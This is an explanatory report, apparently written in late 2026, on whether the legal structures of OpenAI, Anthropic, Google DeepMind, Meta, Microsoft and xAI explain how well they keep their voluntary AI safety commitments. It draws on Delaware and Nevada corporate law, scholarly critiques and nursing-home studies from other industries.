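# Does corporate structure explain why AI developers differ in keeping their safety commitments?

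## The companies, their legal forms and what counts as keeping a commitment

Corporate structure is the legal arrangements that determine who owns a company, who chooses its leaders and whose interests they must weigh. It varies widely among the companies that build the most capable AI models. A charity controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta and Microsoft develop AI inside large publicly traded companies. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, merged with the rocket company SpaceX in 2026.

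All six companies have made safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will test, secure, disclose, delay or withhold AI models. Several of these promises are worded identically because the companies signed the same documents. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their unusual legal forms partly on the argument that an ordinary company would struggle to put safety ahead of its investors. If that argument is right, these two ought to keep promises that the others break.

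### Some company law

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors, which sets the company's priorities and appoints and dismisses its senior executives. Directors owe legal duties to the company. In an ordinary business, those duties amount in practice to making money for shareholders, according to a plain-language guide to OpenAI and Anthropic by the blogger jeanne-s (2026). A subsidiary is a company that another organisation controls. A listed company is one whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. In return for access to the public's money, it must publish accounts and disclose its main risks.

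A charity has no shareholders. Its board must use its money for a stated purpose, and in the United States a state attorney general oversees it. A charity can therefore turn down profitable business without wronging an owner. But it cannot sell shares to raise money, which is a serious handicap for an AI developer because the computing power needed to train a model is very expensive.

The public benefit corporation, or PBC, falls between the two. It is a for-profit company with ordinary investors, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, states that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.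 The duty to balance these interests is weaker than a duty to put the purpose first, and very few people have the right to sue over a breach of it. Nonprofit control, PBC status and Anthropic's trust are all mission-bound structures, meaning legal forms that are supposed to allow or require directors to put a public purpose ahead of profit.

A share class is a group of shares with the same rights, and a company can give one class many votes and another none. Anthropic has five classes. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold mostly Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A but generally no vote. A single Class T share lets the trust elect a majority of the board, and a single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Share counts in *Anthropic’s dual-class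 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the co-founders' combined economic stake at roughly a tenth of the company.

Founder control gives founders a decisive vote larger than their ownership stake. It isn't specific to AI or designed for safety. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. A founder with a majority of the votes can protect a costly safety commitment from impatient investors, but can also drop one without asking them.

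### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple the following July; xAI is not on the list. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, and protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated audio and video, publish reports on significant new models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially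 the same issues come into force.

Where a White House commitment mentions particular models, the July text covers only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, which then meant GPT-4 and its rivals. A company that released a model slightly behind the leaders could skip the promised report without breaking its commitment. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

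The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, signed them at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how the company would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also gives companies two kinds of leeway. They may change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons. They may also withhold details of how they are carrying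 out the commitments if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy tying dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

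Most of these commitments work as if-then rules. For example, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's framework if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

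Each company writes its own framework, so the promises differ, and a simple count of kept promises will favour the companies that promised least. According to METR's comparison, all six companies considered here set conditions for halting deployment, and all but xAI set conditions for halting development. xAI's framework also describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which makes that part of the framework hard to violate.

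California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that follows its framework may be doing so to avoid a penalty, in which case its compliance is weak evidence of how its corporate structure affects its conduct.

### Kept, broken, revised, unverifiable

Adherence means doing what a commitment requires while it is in force. Weakening or deleting a commitment is a revision and needs a separate entry. Otherwise a company could get a perfect score by rewriting each promise shortly before it became inconvenient to keep. Each promise has four possible outcomes.

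Meta promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework before the French summit. It had none when METR first surveyed the field in August 2024, and it published one in February 2025, days before the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the same promise, but both had published frameworks before making it, so they didn't have to do anything new. METR counts frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, but that total is uncertain. METR's *Common Elements* (2025), the March edition of the same survey, mentions that IBM and Samsung had issued similar documents, which METR left out of the count.

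At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading AI developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* relays a Politico report from the following April that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. The three appear to have broken their commitment, but confirming this would require knowing its exact terms and whether they had released any model it covered in the meantime.

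A third possibility is that the company revised the promise before having to act on it. OpenAI did this with a promise about money, not safety. When it began taking investment in 2019, it capped investors' returns at up to $100 for every dollar they put in and promised everything above the cap to its nonprofit. It removed the caps in 2025, as jeanne-s recounts, before it had earned profits on anything like that scale. OpenAI never withheld money it owed under the caps, so a list of broken promises would omit the episode, even though the public lost a claim on what might have been an enormous sum. A revision can also be a breach in itself if, for example, a Seoul signatory loosens its framework without announcing the change and the reasons, because it promised to be open about such changes.

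Finally, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Wang and colleagues used companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024 to assess whether the 16 signatories of the White House commitments had kept them. Eleven, including Meta, scored zero on protecting model weights, meaning that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence of compliance. These companies may guard their weights well but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish such evidence. These cases count as neither kept nor broken. They are common and mostly concern security, where a lapse could do the most harm.

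### Who controls each company

Companies change their legal form, sometimes without announcing it, so we have to match each promise to the form the company had when it made the promise. The table shows the companies' legal forms as of December 2026.

| Company | Original form | Later changes | Who elects the board | Largest vote | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Charity, 2015 | For-profit subsidiary, 2019; subsidiary became a PBC, October 2025 | The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the PBC | The Foundation, on the choice of directors | No |
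| Anthropic | PBC, 2021 | Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023; founders' Class F share, 2026 | The trust elects a majority, shareholders the rest | The co-founders, with 50.1% on general matters | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Private British company, 2010 | Google bought it in 2014; merger with the Google Brain team, 2023 | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold a majority | Yes, through Alphabet |
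| Meta | Ordinary company, 2004 | Stock market listing, 2012 | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority | Yes |
| Microsoft | Partnership, 1975; ordinary company, 1981 | Stock market listing, 1986 | Shareholders | No controlling holder; fund managers have the largest blocks | Yes |
| xAI | Ordinary Nevada company, March 2023 | Benefit corporation, April 2023; ordinary company again, May 2024; merger with SpaceX, 2026 | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |

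The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, and can replace them at any time, through special rights that no other shareholder has. Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model. Yet the Foundation held only 26% of the shares when the reorganisation closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In June 2026, OpenAI submitted a confidential registration statement, a first step toward a listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out going public in 2026, giving safety work as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

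Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The company therefore had no public shareholders when it made its promises in 2023 and 2024, and its record as a listed company covers only a few weeks.

The board that matters for Google DeepMind is Alphabet's. Holders of two share classes elect it (Alphabet, 2026), and the founders' Class B shares carry ten votes each. Nobody outside Alphabet votes on DeepMind separately, so an investor who objects to its safety policy can only raise the matter with Alphabet, which also runs Google Search and YouTube.

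A company can change its legal form without outsiders noticing, as xAI did. It became a benefit corporation, Nevada's near-equivalent of a PBC, a month after it was founded, and gave up the status in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in July 2025. The Institute corrected the entry in a later edition and noted that xAI had still been claiming the status in court in May 2025. xAI signed the Seoul commitments, its most detailed safety promises, in the same month that it gave up the only feature of its charter that required directors to consider the public. It is now publicly traded as part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*).

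### What would have to be true if structure mattered

If legal form changes conduct, OpenAI and Anthropic should keep a given promise more often than Meta, Microsoft or Alphabet when all five made it in the same words and with the same deadline. The gap should be widest for promises that are expensive to keep, such as holding back a model that customers would pay for, and smaller for promises any company can afford to keep, such as publishing a document.

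If corporate structure explains the differences, a company's conduct should also change when its legal form does. A company that gives up benefit status, as xAI did, should become less careful afterwards, unless something else about it improves at the same time. There should also be at least one case in which a trustee, a charity's director or a safety committee used a power that an ordinary company lacks to delay a release or improve its safeguards. Without such a case, a good record could just as well be due to a conscientious chief executive or stubborn staff.

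That last possibility is the selection effect, a correlation that arises because people who already care about safety choose a certain structure. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety concerns and then set up a PBC. They might have kept the same promises if they had run an ordinary company. Comparing companies cannot separate the founders' influence from the effect of the legal form they chose, though comparing one company before and after it changes form under the same management comes closer.

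The small number of companies makes the theory harder to test. Two of the six in the table have mission-bound structures today. The best result for the theory would be for those two to rank first and second for adherence. There are 15 ways to pick two companies out of six, so chance alone would produce that result about 7% of the time. Researchers in many fields look for a probability below 5% before they take a pattern seriously, so even the best result would fall short, and real records are messier.

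Differences other than corporate structure could also explain how well the companies keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues found that the six highest scorers among the White House signatories were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and that companies which signed early tended to score higher than those which signed late. Four of those six, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, are ordinary listed companies, so legal form cannot account for their high scores. Their size, their experience with regulators or having more staff to write reports might explain them.

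The companies are also not independent of one another. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, Google holds shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI. The companies read one another's frameworks and hire one another's researchers. No two have exactly the same mission-bound legal form, so we cannot yet separate the effect of Anthropic's trust, which elects directors, from the effects of everything else about Anthropic. More scores for the same six companies would not solve this problem. Changes within a single company and decisions traceable to a particular legal power are better evidence than a ranking of the companies by score.

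## What the law allows directors to do and who can enforce it

To judge whether a company's legal form explains a safety decision, we need to know what that form lets directors do and who can hold them to it. None of the six companies' legal forms gives the public a right to sue directors for breaking a voluntary safety commitment. But a broken commitment can be evidence in other cases, such as a shareholder's claim that directors neglected the company's stated purpose, or a securities-law claim that the company misled investors.

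### The ordinary corporation

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Many lawyers read the state's law as requiring shareholder primacy, meaning that directors must act in shareholders' interests and may look after employees, customers or the public only as a way of making shareholders richer in the long run. On that reading, a board that delays a profitable model for humanity's sake rather than shareholders' breaches its duty, and a shareholder could sue.

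Such a suit would rarely succeed. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess informed directors who have no conflict of interest. The shareholder would have to prove bad faith (an intent to harm the company or a deliberate neglect of duty) or waste (an utterly irrational decision). According to the legal scholar Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, directors can also easily defend safety measures because an unsafe product can attract lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. Weiss cites scholars who think the rule makes the duty to maximise shareholder wealth practically unenforceable unless directors openly admit to putting something else first.

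The protection weakens once a board decides to sell the company for cash. The board can then no longer justify safety spending by its long-term benefit to shareholders, and directors generally have to set other interests aside. Even when no sale is planned, the board's stated reasons matter. It can hold back a model because a scandal would hurt sales, but it is on weaker ground if it announces that shareholders will lose money and that it accepts the loss.

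Investors in private startups have further reasons not to sue. Venture capital funds depend on their reputation with founders, who may refuse money from a fund that has sued another founder. Startups can also ask investors to waive certain claims in advance, although Delaware courts enforce these waivers only if they are narrow and reasonable, and never for intentional breaches. Weiss gives both as reasons why safety-minded directors have little to fear. Both are much weaker for a listed company, because its public shareholders have signed no waiver and don't depend on founders' goodwill. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026.

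The business judgment rule also protects directors who discuss a risky model, take advice and release it anyway, just as it protects directors who hold it back. An ordinary corporation's board is therefore largely free to be careful, but hardly anyone can force it to be. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that managers have this leeway but still consider ordinary companies badly suited to restraining themselves, because other legal rules and business customs push managers toward profit.

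Shareholders can also replace the directors, which is usually a more serious threat than a lawsuit. In Delaware, even a controlling shareholder has no automatic right to overrule the board, and must dismiss directors who refuse to cooperate. But startup charters often give investors a veto over particular decisions, and a recent addition to Delaware law lets a company sign a contract that requires a shareholder's consent for specified actions. An ordinary corporation could use these tools to give an outside safety body a veto over model releases. Other shareholders might sue over the arrangement, but Weiss expects the business judgment rule to defeat most such challenges.

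### The Delaware public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires their directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit, but it sets no weights or order of priority. A board therefore complies if it gives the public benefit a great deal of weight, and very probably still complies if the weight is small.

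Section 365 limits what anyone can do if directors balance competing interests badly. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company is supposed to benefit. They satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test close to the business judgment rule. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director with a large shareholding can still count as disinterested when weighing safety against revenue.

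PBC status mainly lets directors be frank about their reasons. They can record in the minutes that a delay will cost money and that they chose it for the public's sake, without having to present it as good business. This makes little difference for most safety measures, because a business case is easy to find. It could matter for the Seoul signatories' most drastic promise, which is to withhold a model altogether if they cannot reduce its risks enough. If rivals are about to release something similar, a board might struggle to argue that withholding its own model will make shareholders richer.

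Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they own enough shares. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2%. At OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that, while an employee with a small holding would have to join with other shareholders. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply. Anthropic's listing therefore made it possible for many more shareholders to sue.

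Those people are investors, though, and their financial interests are part of the balance. Under the same section, a shareholder could sue Anthropic for neglecting safety or for spending too much on it. Weiss notes that Delaware has no reported suits of this kind, but there have been few companies to sue. Weiss cites a count by Dorff and colleagues of 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 investments by venture capital funds overall. We therefore can't tell from the lack of suits whether PBC boards take their public purposes seriously, but it does mean that a director at Anthropic or OpenAI has little reason to expect one.

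A successful plaintiff might not get much, partly because the subchapter names no remedy. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance interests as the law requires doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A shareholder would therefore more realistically seek a court order blocking a decision than damages from the directors.

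PBCs must also report to their shareholders at least every two years on how well they have promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives, picks the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results. The company doesn't have to publish the report or hire an outside certifier unless its charter or bylaws require it. The section doesn't require an AI developer's report to mention its safety framework or list the times the company departed from it.

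Public benefit corporation (PBC) status has become easier to drop. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) contained a section on special votes and on appraisal rights, which let dissenting shareholders demand a court-assessed price for their shares. The current text has neither. A PBC can now become an ordinary corporation under the general rules for amending a charter, which normally require board approval and a majority of the voting power.

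### Nevada's version

xAI was a benefit corporation in Nevada for just over a year. On paper, Nevada asks for more than Delaware does. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter, the company must pursue a "general public benefit", which means a material positive impact on society and the environment that someone can assess against an independent standard. Directors have to consider the effects of their decisions on employees, customers, communities and the environment as well as on shareholders. They need not put any of these first unless the company has stated that a specific public benefit takes priority.

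The company must also report every year and, if it has a website, post the report there. The directors must say in the report whether they think the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public purposes and, if so, how. An outsider could learn much more from this than from a Delaware report that only shareholders see, but the directors still judge their own performance and nobody has to audit their assessment.

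Enforcement is as narrow as in Delaware. Those who can sue are the company, a director, holders of 2% of a class of shares, holders of 5% of a parent company, and anyone else the company names in its articles or bylaws. This list excludes the state attorney general and people whom a product might harm. The company owes no money damages for failing to create a public benefit. If a court finds an unjustified breach, it may order reimbursement of the plaintiff's legal costs.

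Nevada makes benefit corporation status harder to give up than Delaware does. Holders of two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares must agree, including classes that normally have no vote. If xAI followed the statute when it dropped the status in May 2024, its investors approved the change by a large majority. They had no duty to tell anyone else. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, even Musk's lawyer appeared not to know a year later. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), still analysed xAI as a benefit corporation and noted that Musk, its founder, was the only director. No other director could therefore have brought a case.

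According to *Nevada Amends Corporate Law to Attract Incorporations* (2025), the state's amendments leave the controlling shareholder of an ordinary Nevada company with one duty to other shareholders, which is not to pressure directors or officers into certain breaches that enrich the controller at those shareholders' expense. The controller has no duty to the public. A controller who pressed the board to abandon a safety test would violate the duty to shareholders only if the pressure was part of a self-interested deal of this sort.

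### The charity

A charity's directors have a firmer duty than a PBC's, because they have no investors' returns to weigh against its purpose. At OpenAI, this duty applies to the Foundation, while the company that builds the models is a PBC. The PBC's directors must balance investors' returns against its purpose, subject to conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set in 2025. The earlier arrangement appeared stricter. OpenAI's for-profit arm began in 2019 as a limited partnership, and the business later operated through a limited liability company (LLC), whose founding agreement can change or remove the duties that managers owe to investors. Weiss quotes OpenAI's statement that its duty to its mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of" its investors' and employees' financial stake.

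Only the existing directors of a typical charity elect its board. McDonnell and Rozenshtein call this a potentially severe accountability problem, because a charity has no shareholders to vote out or sue a board that becomes self-serving, incompetent or confused about its mission. That leaves the state attorney general, who can ask a court to stop a charity from misusing its assets or abandoning its purpose.

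Attorneys general seldom do this. Weiss quotes a forthcoming article by Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg that describes enforcement as often weak, with limited resources and infrequent action. OpenAI was an exception because its plans attracted so much attention. In April 2025 a public letter, *Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories included three Nobel laureates, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block its proposed restructuring. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes an amicus brief (a submission from people who are not parties to a lawsuit) in which former employees urged a federal court to take the limits of OpenAI's original nonprofit form seriously.

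Even an energetic attorney general is better placed to police a charity's sale of its assets than its judgment about a model's safety. A sale produces contracts and valuations that lawyers know how to examine. Judging whether safeguards "sufficiently minimise" a biological risk requires technical evidence that the developer produces and mostly keeps private. We should therefore expect attorney general supervision to affect major restructurings more than day-to-day adherence to a safety framework.

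### The wholly owned subsidiary

Under Delaware law, the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are expected to run it for the parent company's benefit. The parent is the only shareholder, so only it can elect or dismiss the directors, or sue them as a shareholder. Google DeepMind's parent is Alphabet, whose board can invoke the business judgment rule if Alphabet's shareholders sue over a broken safety commitment.

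A subsidiary's directors have to follow the parent's priorities, which depend on the parent's purpose and owners, so subsidiary status is not harmful in itself. Before 2025, a charity completely controlled OpenAI's LLC, and this arrangement was meant to make the business serve the charity's purpose. In a listed technology group, the subsidiary has to serve the interests of a company that sells advertising, cloud computing and other products.

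A subsidiary's managers may also have promised one another, or the parent, that a special board or committee will oversee safety. The parent can dissolve that board or committee unless the parent has signed a binding contract or given someone else a class of shares with real powers.

### Why scholars doubt that the forms work

The legal texts allow a safety-minded board to act under any of these forms. Scholars disagree mainly about whether directors with unusual legal powers can use them against people whose money, computing power or expertise the company needs.

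After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, the law professor Roberto Tallarita drew five lessons from the episode in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), an early version of the sceptical case. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), one lesson is that a company serious about a social purpose must constrain its executives as well as its investors. Another is that creative structures will struggle to contain the profit motive, a tendency the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Tallarita concludes that only governments can manage catastrophic risk in the long term.

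The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the same idea to OpenAI. Microsoft supplied money and computing power, and the staff were nearly irreplaceable, so they were able to make the board reconsider without needing seats on it. But one episode can't establish a general tendency. To show drift, we would need evidence that mission-bound companies move toward profit faster than ordinary companies under the same competitive pressure. If all of them loosen their commitments together, competition is a simpler explanation than a failure of governance.

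Weiss explains that investors usually fund a startup in stages, so they can make the next payment conditional on a change of plan. Large technology companies can set similar conditions on the computing power they supply, and founders can threaten to leave. Weiss imagines a company under a perfectly public-spirited controller, whom we can call a steward. The company has a product almost ready and could add a safety feature that raises the product's net value to society by 10 points. Its only investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases the product immediately. Without funding the company would close, which has a value of zero.

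| Net value to society without the feature | With the feature | Steward's choice without the threat | Steward's choice under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Don't release | Don't release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, a steward with ideal motives gives in and accepts the product without the feature, because a flawed but useful product is better than none. If the company had promised the public to include the feature, it would break that promise even though the person controlling it cared only about the public. Giving someone with good motives the power to elect directors therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its commitments.

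The example depends on the investor being irreplaceable. A company with several willing backers could refuse and go elsewhere, so the same legal structure might work when money is plentiful and fail when it is scarce. If a less careful rival would take over the customers, closing the company might be worth less than zero to society, and the steward would concede even more readily. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic achieves little if Microsoft or Google goes ahead at full speed.

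Weiss also questions whether outsiders would make better decisions. People with no financial stake have fewer conflicts of interest, but they generally know less about the technology than the founders do. They may miss a danger, or block a safe product because they suspect the founders' motives. This is a good objection to giving outsiders open-ended control over what a company builds, but a weaker one to having them enforce a safety framework that already specifies the tests and thresholds. They would mainly have to check whether the company did what it promised, although they would still depend on its staff for accurate results.

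Limits on investors' profits don't solve the problem either, and can make it worse. In another of Weiss's examples, two people each own half of a company worth $100 million, and a proposed safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. An owner with no profit cap expects to gain $2.5 million, because their $50 million share would become worth either $60 million or $45 million. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million would share in the loss but not the gain, so they expect to lose $2.5 million and have a financial reason to vote against the feature. With a much lower cap of $5 million, the owner would get the same payout either way and might support the feature out of mild goodwill. OpenAI's original cap of up to 100 times the investment was so high that it may not have affected early investors' decisions.

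Weiss concludes that the public should look at who is most indispensable to a company rather than at its legal form. The argument is persuasive about what can go wrong, but it is theoretical, and Weiss says two companies are too few to separate the effects of structure from everything else about them. The argument also concerns startups that need investors to survive, so it applies less clearly to a company that is profitable or has just raised a very large sum on the stock market.

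Fan and Nguyen reach a similar conclusion from case studies of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They find overlapping investors and conflicts of interest at all three, and an open boardroom dispute at OpenAI. They infer from the departure of safety researchers in 2024 that OpenAI's combination of a charity and a business was ineffective. That inference goes too far, because researchers might leave an ordinary company over the same disagreements, perhaps sooner, and Fan and Nguyen don't include an ordinary company in their comparison.

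Fan and Nguyen propose legally requiring AI startups to have a safety committee of three independent directors with relevant expertise, modelled on the audit committees of listed companies. The committee would recommend a compliance system to the full board and require regular audits, which could make broken commitments easier to detect. But Fan and Nguyen do not give the committee the power to stop a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, so a board could proceed against its advice.

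### The case for insulation

Defenders of mission-bound structures can accept most of this. Their argument may hold even if the law doesn't require directors to be cautious, as long as the law permits caution, investors cannot dismiss directors for it, and some directors want to be cautious.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein make the best-developed version of this argument. They think benefit corporation status achieves little by itself, because it relies on statements of purpose, duties and disclosure, which a company can satisfy while pursuing profit. They are more hopeful about OpenAI's charity and Anthropic's trust, which change who chooses the decision-makers. They also note that European companies controlled by charitable foundations generally have financial results comparable with those of ordinary companies. They conclude that it is too early to judge the AI developers, and warn that a reassuring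 structure might lead governments to regulate less than they should.

Investors seem to take insulation seriously. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want profits, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice. The title refers to the ice-cream maker whose independent board clashed with its corporate owner over the brand's social mission. According to Governance Intelligence, they present this risk as the opposite of the usual worry that such companies will drift toward commerce. Fried and Reiter say it can explain why Anthropic's investors have a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of them remove the guardians. Investors would have little reason to want a kill switch for a body they expected to be powerless. The kill switch also makes Anthropic's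 insulation incomplete.

The trustees may have legal reasons to hesitate before removing a director. Fan and Nguyen point out that the business judgment rule protects Anthropic's directors, while trust law holds trustees to a stricter standard and may require them to justify a removal. A trustee who dismisses a director for neglecting safety could therefore face closer scrutiny than the director did. Fan and Nguyen also expect directors to anticipate the trustees' wishes and adjust to them informally. If so, the trust could influence Anthropic without publicly using its powers, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was having any effect.

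The insulation argument is hard to test. If a structure helps only when leaders already care about safety, a good record could be due to the leaders, which is the selection effect again. Long periods in which everybody agrees provide very little evidence either way. We can better distinguish the two explanations when someone tries to remove a leader who wants to be careful, because owners can replace that leader under an ordinary structure but may have to accept the leader's decision under a mission-bound one. We can also distinguish them when a careless chief executive faces a charity or trust with the power to intervene.

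### Five predictions

If corporate structure explains how well AI developers keep their safety commitments, the following should be true, though the law gives us stronger grounds to expect some of these than others.

1. **Boards that answer to a charity block or delay more releases than boards that shareholders elect.** Their duty is to a purpose, and investors cannot vote them out. Weiss's reasoning suggests that they will nevertheless give way when they depend heavily on one investor, supplier or group of staff. A delay counts in favour of the prediction only if the charity's board or its committee caused it, since companies also postpone models for commercial reasons.

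2. **A developer's record gets worse when mission-bound control weakens.** The fair comparison is between similar promises before and after the change. Revisions have to count alongside breaches.

3. **Public benefit corporations keep their commitments better than ordinary corporations.** The statutes offer the least support for this one, since they add a weak duty that almost nobody can enforce. It is also hard to test. Gadinis (2026) describes a convergence of leading AI developers on the PBC form, but OpenAI also has a controlling charity and Anthropic has a trust, so a good record at either might have nothing to do with PBC status. xAI had benefit status without either kind of insulation, but it gave the status up in the same month that it signed the Seoul commitments.

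4. **Developers inside larger companies keep fewer commitments than independent ones.** Their managers answer to a parent with other products to sell. The opposite result is quite possible, because a rich parent can pay for a delay that would frighten a startup's investors.

5. **A financially disinterested body that elects directors intervenes visibly at least once.** It might replace a director, refuse to reappoint one or publicly object to a decision. One quiet year would be weak evidence against the prediction, given how much influence could be informal. Silence after a serious and well-documented breach would be much stronger evidence.

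## Studies of legal form and conduct in other industries

Six AI developers are too few to show whether legal form changes conduct, but some other industries have thousands of organisations doing the same work under different forms. Most of the research is on nursing homes. Fewer studies cover PBCs outside AI and companies controlled by charitable foundations, a structure common in Denmark.

### Contract failure

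A nonprofit may earn a profit but may not pay it out to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this ban matters most when customers cannot judge what they are buying, which he called contract failure. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, use his example of a nursing home. A resident may be too frail to assess the care, complain or move elsewhere, and an insurer often pays the bill. A for-profit owner can cut staff and keep the savings, while a nonprofit's managers have less reason to cut staff because they cannot take the savings as profit. When customers can easily compare products, the ban adds little protection, and Hansmann expected investor-owned companies to be more efficient.

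Managers can gain from poor service in other ways, however. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) points out that bad care takes less effort as well as less money, so a nonprofit's managers may let care slip to make their own work easier. An untrustworthy provider can also adopt the nonprofit form, so the form is an unreliable sign of quality. Hwang and Lund add that foundations control companies such as IKEA and the car-parts maker Mahle, whose products buyers can easily compare. They also doubt that families give much weight to a nursing home's legal status when choosing one.

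These last two objections are mainly about why nonprofits exist. Nonprofit homes could give better care even if no family chose them for that reason, and researchers have directly tested whether they do.

### Nursing homes

Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, reviewed 82 articles with results dating from 1965 to 2003. All statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three, while the remaining studies had less consistent results. The researchers pooled the results for the four most common measures of quality. In the table, a value of 1 means no difference between the two types of home.

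| Measure | Nonprofit homes relative to for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amount or quality of staffing | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Odds of pressure ulcers | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Odds of physical restraint | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Deficiencies that inspectors recorded | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

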